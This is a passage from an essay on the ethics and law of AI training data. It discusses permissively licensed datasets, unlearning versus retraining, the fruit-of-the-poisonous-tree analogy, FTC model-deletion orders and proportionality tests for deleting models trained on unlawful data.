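A third permissive dataset, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu, a respected collection of web pages. The 2025 paper that introduced it says this challenges the assumption that capable models need indiscriminately scraped copyrighted text. But Nezhurina and colleagues found that almost all of its strength came from two tests that reward text resembling instructions. On the other nine, it averaged 0.59 against 0.64 for FineWeb-Edu. MixtureVitae also includes much computer-generated text. If the models that wrote this text had learned from pirated books, a critic could object to it as people objected to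 the generated pictures used to train Adobe's Firefly. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of their dataset because its legal status was unsettled.

For some narrow tasks, using less data reduces accuracy only slightly. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that keeping only permissively licensed articles reduced the training set from 2,657 articles to 1,431, and accuracy fell by about 1.2 percentage points.

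These results show that developers could make a useful language model without taking text from authors who hadn't offered it. They don't show that developers could have made the best models that way. Comma is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and both it and the models in the stricter comparison are small. A developer in 2020 would also have had much less text to work with, because about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

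Whether developers could have avoided tainted data also depends on the kind of data. LAION's cleaning removed only about 1% of its dataset, so no developer can claim that the abuse photographs were unavoidable.

Books are a harder case, but a company could have bought licences for many of them. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. By that estimate, developers saved billions by not paying, but the expense doesn't show that they had no choice.

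Small creators are harder to reach. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, describes asking the original authors for permission as infeasible at web scale. That is probably true, but if training without consent is wrong, that difficulty is a reason to use less of the web, as the project did.

Using openly licensed data doesn't settle every question of consent. An illustrator who put a drawing under an open licence in 2010 probably wasn't thinking of image generators. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that most open licences expressly cover uses not yet invented. Many of these licences also require credit, and no one can yet reliably trace an output back to the works that shaped it. The illustrator agreed to much more than someone whose drawing a company took without asking, though perhaps not to everything that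 has happened since.

### What removal can't give back

Suppose a developer copied drawings from 1,000 illustrators, trained an image generator on them, and made £10 million in profit from it over two years. After complaints, it spent £2 million on computing to train a new model without the drawings. It no longer uses the illustrators' work, but none of the £2 million went to them, and it still has £8 million, some of which it earned with their drawings.

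The developer also hasn't undone the copying. If a courier steals a bicycle, works with it for two years and then returns it, the owner can still ask to be paid for those two years. The illustrators lost the chance to refuse, and the developer is respecting their refusal two years late.

Some gains from the data can also remain in the model. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. The company later stops the model from answering the problems in that data, but the model can still solve many similar ones. Under the strict definition of unlearning, the model should keep that ability only if it would have had it without training on the solutions.

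Exact retraining meets this standard, but it can't remove what the developer gained outside the weights, such as customers, reputation and whatever its engineers learned from the first model. If the developer trains the new model on pictures made by the old one, the illustrators' work may still influence the outputs even though none of their drawings are in the dataset.

Retraining poses a problem for anyone who thinks a wrong in a model's history taints its outputs. It changes which data shaped the weights, but the old model is still part of the new one's history, because it helped pay for the new one. If history alone were enough for taint, even exact retraining would not clean the model. A small ε would give no reason to drop an objection based on history, just as someone who objects to a blood diamond because of where the money went has no reason to be satisfied by how it looks.

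A small ε does help someone who fears that the weights will reveal her photograph. If nobody can tell the unlearned model from one that was never trained on the photograph, the unlearned model can hardly expose her more than the other would. The right remedy therefore depends on the complaint. Bogen and colleagues observe that if the problem is lack of consent, blocking outputs may be irrelevant. A woman who objects to a company using her photograph at all has reason to want the model retrained without it, even if the model would never produce a picture of her. If strangers are generating pictures of her from other photographs, retraining won't stop them, but a filter might.

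An illustrator who has lost commissions may get little from either removal or unlearning. Comma's results suggest that a model trained without her work could compete with her almost as well, at least if open pictures are as useful as open text. She may reasonably prefer a share of the money. With removal on request, she also has to find out that her drawings are in the dataset and prove that they are hers, when the developer could have asked before copying them.

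If a model has memorised a photograph of someone's abuse, paying the survivor is a poor substitute for removing the photograph. The survivor needs the developer to stop distributing the model's weights and train new ones without it, and even that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

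## Does the poisonous-tree rule fit models, and when should a model be destroyed?

A developer that promises to retrain a model can keep selling the old one until then. Regulators and claimants have therefore begun to ask for model deletion, an order to destroy a model whose developer obtained or used data unlawfully. Some of them compare it to an American rule of evidence. When police search a house illegally, a criminal court normally excludes both what they found and whatever it led them to, which lawyers call the fruit of the poisonous tree. The cases behind the rule point to a more practical idea than the inherited moral stain the phrase suggests.

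### Three cases about evidence

In 1919 federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father and, while holding them, took papers from the office of the family's lumber company without authority. A judge made the government return the originals, but officials had already copied them and used what they learned to subpoena the originals. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not return the papers and still benefit from having read them. A developer is in much the same position if it deletes unlawfully collected photographs but keeps the model it trained on them.

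The image of the tree comes from *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about illegal wiretaps. The Court said that the defendant must first show that the police broke the law, and then gets a chance to show that a substantial part of the case depends on that violation. The prosecution can reply that its evidence came from another source.

In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), drug agents broke into James Wah Toy's home behind his San Francisco laundry without good enough grounds to arrest him. Toy told them about a dealer, who handed over heroin and implicated both Toy and Wong Sun. The Court excluded the heroin from the case against Toy but allowed prosecutors to use it against Wong Sun, because taking it from the dealer had violated none of Wong Sun's rights. Exclusion therefore depended on whose rights the agents had violated rather than on a taint in the heroin itself.

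The Supreme Court used to exclude illegally obtained evidence both to deter police misconduct and to keep judges from becoming accomplices in lawbreaking. Since the 1970s it has increasingly treated deterrence as the rule's only purpose. Excluding a murder weapon found in an illegal search gives the police less reason to conduct another. It doesn't repair the harm done by the search or make the fingerprints on the weapon any less genuine. The analogy therefore supports deleting a model only if deletion would change how developers behave, and it doesn't support the claim that a generated picture is morally tainted.

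### Four exceptions

The first exception is for evidence with an independent source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents illegally entered a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, and then got a search warrant without mentioning the entry. The Court said that prosecutors could use the bales if the agents would have applied for the warrant even without the illegal entry. Similarly, a developer might train one model on a pirated medical textbook, then license the book and train a second model from scratch. The second model is not a fruit of the piracy, even if it gives identical answers. The case is harder if the developer bought the licence only because it learned from the first model how valuable the book was, although the publisher has at least agreed to the second use and been paid for it.

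Inevitable discovery covers evidence that the police would have found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective got a murder suspect to reveal where a girl's body was without his lawyer present. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area, so the Court allowed the evidence. A developer would have a similar defence if it had signed a contract to use a picture library from June but copied the pictures in May. Claiming that it would have bought a licence if someone had insisted would not be enough, because anyone who copies without permission can claim that.

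A court may also admit evidence if its connection with the illegal act has become weak enough. Agents had arrested Wong Sun without proper grounds too, but the Court allowed a statement he made after going home and returning voluntarily several days later. Similarly, a hospital might use a chatbot trained on pirated novels to write a letter asking patients to share their scans, then train a model on the scans of those who agree. The novels may have influenced the letter, but the patients' decisions come between the piracy and the new model.

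The good-faith exception comes from *United States v. Leon* (1984), in which police reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued. A start-up could make a similar argument if it bought face photographs after checking the supplier's consent forms, which turned out to be forged. But the supplier, unlike a judge issuing a warrant, profits from the transaction, so the start-up should need more than the supplier's word. The start-up could also keep using the model for years after discovering the forgery, so its good faith is a much weaker reason to let it keep the model than to spare it punishment for the training.

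### Would deletion deter a company?

The threat of deletion might deter a company more effectively than the exclusion of evidence deters the police, because the company would lose the model it wanted the data for, whereas an officer loses no money when a case collapses. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, points out that companies usually want data to use it. If a regulator makes them delete only the data, they may keep most of the benefit, and the old model can help them train the next one. A large enough fine could deter them equally well, but officials find it hard to set the amount, and a company that has paid may keep using a model that harms people.

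The size of fine needed depends on how likely the company is to get caught:

smallest fine that deters = gain from the unlawful data / chance of getting caught

Suppose a company could add £1 million to the value of a £100 million model by copying an archive unlawfully. If the chance of detection is 5%, a fine must exceed £20 million to make the copying unprofitable on average. Destroying the model would also deter the company, but would cost it five times as much as that fine. If the chance is 50%, a fine of just over £2 million is enough, and deletion would cost about fifty times as much. The two penalties are equal only if the chance of detection is about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show that deletion can deter without being adjusted to the offence, and that it can therefore be much harsher than necessary.

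Excluding evidence also hurts innocent people, since a burglar may go free and rob someone else. The loss to innocent users is therefore not a decisive objection to deleting a model. But anyone with a lawful use for an excluded document can still read it, while deletion takes the model away from everyone who relies on the developer for it. A closer equivalent to exclusion would be to bar the developer from earning money from the model but let a hospital keep using it for a time.

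The loss may also fall on the wrong company. If a data supplier breaks the law and sells photographs to a developer who had no reason to suspect it, the developer loses its model to a deletion order, while the supplier may already have spent the money. As Wilf-Townsend notes, if the developer has published the weights, an order against the developer will not normally bind the people who downloaded them.

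### Hiding a source behind another model

A copyright owner in the United States normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that developers could make both almost impossible to prove by training models on synthetic data, which is the output of other models.

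A developer could train a model on 10,000 pirated novels, have it write a million short stories, and filter out any story that repeats a passage from the novels. The developer could then train a second model on the remaining stories and use the second model's stories to train a third. A novelist who inspected the third model's training data would not find her book there, and the model might never write anything that resembles it. Yet the model might have got much of its skill with dialogue from novels like hers. Training repeatedly on a model's own outputs can make models worse, but Mukherjee and Chang cite research suggesting that developers can avoid this with human or automated feedback.

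Their proposal adapts the poisonous-tree rule in five steps.

1. **Trigger.** A court finds that a developer infringed copyright in training a model, either because it obtained the works unlawfully or because its copying was not fair use.
2. **Derivation.** The claimant presents initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. The later developer may have started from the first model's weights, trained its own model to imitate the first one, or relied on the first one's outputs for a material part of its data.
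3. **Presumption.** The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise. American patent law has a similar rule for products that someone may have made by a patented process, since the manufacturer knows how it made them and the patent owner usually doesn't.
4. **Rebuttal.** The developer can show that the later model has a clean lineage, using dataset records, licences and a history of saved weights. Or it can show that it has removed the taint, by retraining on clean data or by unlearning that independent auditors have verified.
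5. **Remedy.** If the developer fails, the court chooses from a range of responses. It might disable one component, keep the model off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken, or order royalties. Destruction is for exceptional cases.

The fourth step is close to the original rule because a clean lineage is an independent source. Approximate unlearning often fails careful audits, so many developers would in practice have to retrain.

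### Testing the proposal

Mukherjee and Chang's description of their proposal as a rule of evidence that creates no new rights is not quite convincing. A rule of evidence helps a court find out whether someone copied a work. Under their proposal, a developer could prove that its model never produces anything similar to a protected work and still lose, because it had failed to prove where the model came from. Selling the model or its outputs would be actionable. If the third model in the chain were an image generator, the card company could face a claim over a picture of a teapot that resembles nobody's drawing. Courts could reduce damages for an innocent company, as Mukherjee and Chang suggest, but it is hard to see whose copying the claim would deter.

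The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict poisonous-tree rule could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. He proposed considering the wrongdoer's state of mind, how likely the wrongdoing was to be detected, and how much the final product contributed of its own. Mukherjee and Chang reply that courts can't apply these tests to a long chain of models, because intentions are spread over many people and nobody can separate one input's contribution from the rest. That may be true of the tenth model in a chain, but for the second, a court could often find out whether the developer knew where its synthetic data came from. The developer's knowledge seems too important to consider only when choosing a remedy.

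The burden of proof may also fall on a developer that lacks the evidence. Mukherjee and Chang justify the burden by arguing that developers can cheaply show where a model came from. A developer should know which stories it bought, but if an unrelated company's model wrote them, the developer may be unable to find out what that model was trained on. Large companies could also afford better records than small ones, though Mukherjee and Chang hope that standard certificates for clean datasets will narrow the gap.

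Critics will also say that the rule discourages innovation. Mukherjee and Chang answer that it would move investment towards lawful data, much as licensed music services grew after courts stopped the file-sharing service Napster. They add that enormous lawsuits with uncertain outcomes may deter small developers more than a demanding rule would. This is plausible, but developers often can't identify everyone whose work is on the web, whereas music services knew whom to pay.

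The trigger limits the proposal's usefulness as well as the damage. Mukherjee and Chang give the ruling against ROSS, the legal search company, as a typical trigger, but ROSS has shut down and its system only quoted judgments, so few later models probably descend from it. A developer can also avoid the trigger by settling before a court rules against its model. The finding normally binds only the developer that lost, so an unrelated company that trained on the model's outputs could contest the whole question again.

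Even so, the proposal improves on a rule that treats any trace as contamination. For Adobe's Firefly, a court would have to ask whether pictures from another image generator were a material part of the training data, which is a sensible question. Requiring developers to disclose where their synthetic data came from also seems reasonable, because otherwise a company could infringe copyright in training one model and then sell another trained on its output. It would be better to go no further unless the claimant can show that the developer knew about the infringement, or that the later model still gets much of its value from the copied works.

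### The FTC's orders

While scholars debated such rules, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, was already ordering companies to delete models. The first order, in 2019, was against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC said the company had falsely told Facebook users that it would not collect identifying information, then used their data to train ad-targeting algorithms. It ordered the company to destroy the data and anything derived from them "in whole or in part", including algorithms. Cambridge Analytica had shut down the year before, so the order mattered mainly as a warning to others.

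The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, misled users about whether they could keep their photographs out of face-recognition training and whether it deleted their pictures when they deactivated their accounts. A 2021 order required the company to delete both the photographs and the models it had developed with them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this "an important course correction". He had objected in 2019 when the agency fined Google over children's data from YouTube but let it keep an algorithm that the data had improved. The third such order came in 2022, against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected children's information unlawfully.

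The FTC used similar wording against the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the software company Avast in 2024. But when it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping recordings of children talking to its Alexa assistant, it restricted future training and let Amazon keep the models it had already trained.

Margot Kaminski suggests in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, that the FTC's history helps explain the deletion orders. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use one of its main powers to make companies hand over past profits. Kaminski thinks Chopra and a fellow commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, may have been building a replacement. Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion survives the ruling because it concerns future use and involves no payment. But when he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy, and the FTC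 had never had to defend its authority to order it.

In January 2025 the FTC issued similar orders against two data brokers, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. That month it also settled with the game company Cognosphere. It alleged that Cognosphere had collected some data unlawfully, but apparently did not seek deletion.

Private claimants now want the same remedy. The *New York Times* asked a court in 2023 to destroy every OpenAI model that incorporates its work, and the publisher Ziff Davis made a similar request in April 2025. American copyright law allows but doesn't require judges to order the destruction of things used to make unlawful copies. Anthropic's settlement with authors had a milder outcome and left Claude intact.

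### "No bad bytes"

Wilf-Townsend says the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data requires the whole model to be destroyed. He thinks the existing orders may well have been fair, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built fairly specialised tools that got most of their value from the disputed data. The same wording would have very different consequences for a large language model. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and the complete works of Shakespeare make up about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If using Shakespeare had been illegal, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, even though the model would write computer code about as well without having been trained on *Hamlet*.

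FTC officials have called destroying a model "algorithmic disgorgement", after the legal remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. Wilf-Townsend objects that disgorgement covers only the profit attributable to the wrong. A "no bad bytes" rule could also turn a small claim into a threat to a company's existence. The owner of one 500-word blog post could demand a huge settlement, because the company might otherwise lose a model worth billions.

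He therefore first asks, at least roughly, how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, a court should normally be willing to order the model deleted. If not, the court should consider three other factors.

- **Culpability.** A company that repeatedly ignored the law deserves harsher treatment than one that reasonably believed its data were lawful.
- **Hardship.** The court should compare the harm of deleting the model with the harm of keeping it, including the effects on other people. Wilf-Townsend compares a builder who puts a wall slightly over a neighbour's boundary by mistake. Courts often let the wall stand and make the builder pay, if moving it would cost far more than the strip of land is worth.
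- **Alternatives.** A filter, further training, unlearning or a compulsory licence might solve the problem at less cost.

Kaminski makes the good objection that a test based on value brings back difficult calculations. One advantage of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on lost privacy. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often do. Nobody needs an exact figure to see that one novel contributes little to a chatbot and that Everalbum's users contributed a great deal to its face-recognition system.

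A more serious difficulty is that each claimant's share may look trivial even when thousands have the same complaint. Wilf-Townsend suggests that group lawsuits are the best way to deal with this, since a court can then weigh all the claimants' interests together.

Deletion may also destroy something useful, which raises Parr's worry about waste. Wilf-Townsend points out that a private claimant who wins a deletion order can agree not to enforce it in return for payment, so the victims receive some of the model's value. The FTC can't bargain as easily on behalf of millions of app users, and it would look odd for a regulator to sell permission to keep breaking the law. Public agencies therefore have a reason to be more cautious about deletion than private claimants.

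### Matching the remedy to the harm

Even a proportionate order may address the wrong problem. Kaminski's review describes legal scholar Christina Lee's argument that "algorithmic disgorgement" is now used for two different remedies. One addresses how a developer got its data, while the other, which resembles a product recall, addresses what a model does, whether or not anyone broke the law in making it.

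The Rite Aid case shows that deleting a model may not fix harm caused by the way a system is used. The FTC accused the chain of using a face-recognition system that wrongly matched customers with suspected criminals, and ordered it to delete customers' photographs and any models derived from them. But outside companies had supplied the system, and much of the harm came from the way Rite Aid used it. Deleting a model trained on customers' photographs would not change the instructions given to staff who followed innocent customers around a shop. The FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which addressed the problem much more directly.

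Another advantage of recalls is that a regulator can start with a warning or a repair and take a product off the market only if that fails. Lee also stresses that many businesses may depend on one large model, so deleting it could disrupt hospitals and shops that had no part in the wrongdoing. This makes deletion least suitable for large models, which are also the most likely to contain some unlawful data.

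### A face-recognition model and a chatbot

Two imaginary cases show how these factors work together. In the first, a photo-storage company promises to erase its users' pictures when they close their accounts, but secretly keeps two million of the pictures and trains a small face-recognition model only on those. In the second, a developer trains a chatbot on 13 trillion tokens. A contractor supplied 1.3 million of these, or one in ten million, all from private messages, and falsely assured the developer that the writers had agreed.

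| Factor | Face-recognition model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Value due to the unlawful data | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Culpability | High, since the company knew it was breaking its promise | Low, if the developer made reasonable checks |
| Harm of keeping the model | The company goes on profiting from a deception | Slight, unless the model has memorised messages |
| Harm of deleting it | Customers lose a feature until the company builds another | Many people and businesses lose a tool they rely on |
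| Alternatives | Removing the unlawful data would mean starting again | Filters, compensation, and a next model without the messages |

The company should have to delete the face-recognition model. Letting the company keep it would reward the deception, and customers can manage for a few months without an app that sorts their photographs by face. Deletion would not compensate the people in the pictures, so they should also receive money. If a hospital depended on the model to identify unconscious patients, it might need time to find a replacement, but the company shouldn't earn anything from the model meanwhile.

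Deleting the chatbot would be excessive. The developer should remove the messages from its dataset, leave them out of the next model and compensate the writers. If it knew that the contractor was lying, it should also pay a fine large enough to make such purchases unprofitable. Even then, the case for deletion would be weak, because the people who rely on the chatbot would lose far more than the developer gained from the messages.

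That could change if the chatbot had memorised a message giving the address of a woman in hiding. The message adds nothing to the model's value, so the first part of Wilf-Townsend's test would count strongly against deletion, but the harm might be severe. A filter might be enough if people could use the chatbot only through the developer's service. If the developer was about to publish the weights, no filter could protect her, and a court should block publication until the developer had retrained the model without the message.

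Neither order would affect most outputs people already have. The FTC's standard wording is broad enough to cover material in the company's own files, but a user who has saved a letter from the chatbot is not a party to the case. Deterrence is not a reason to take the letter away either, since the user had no say in how the developer got its data.
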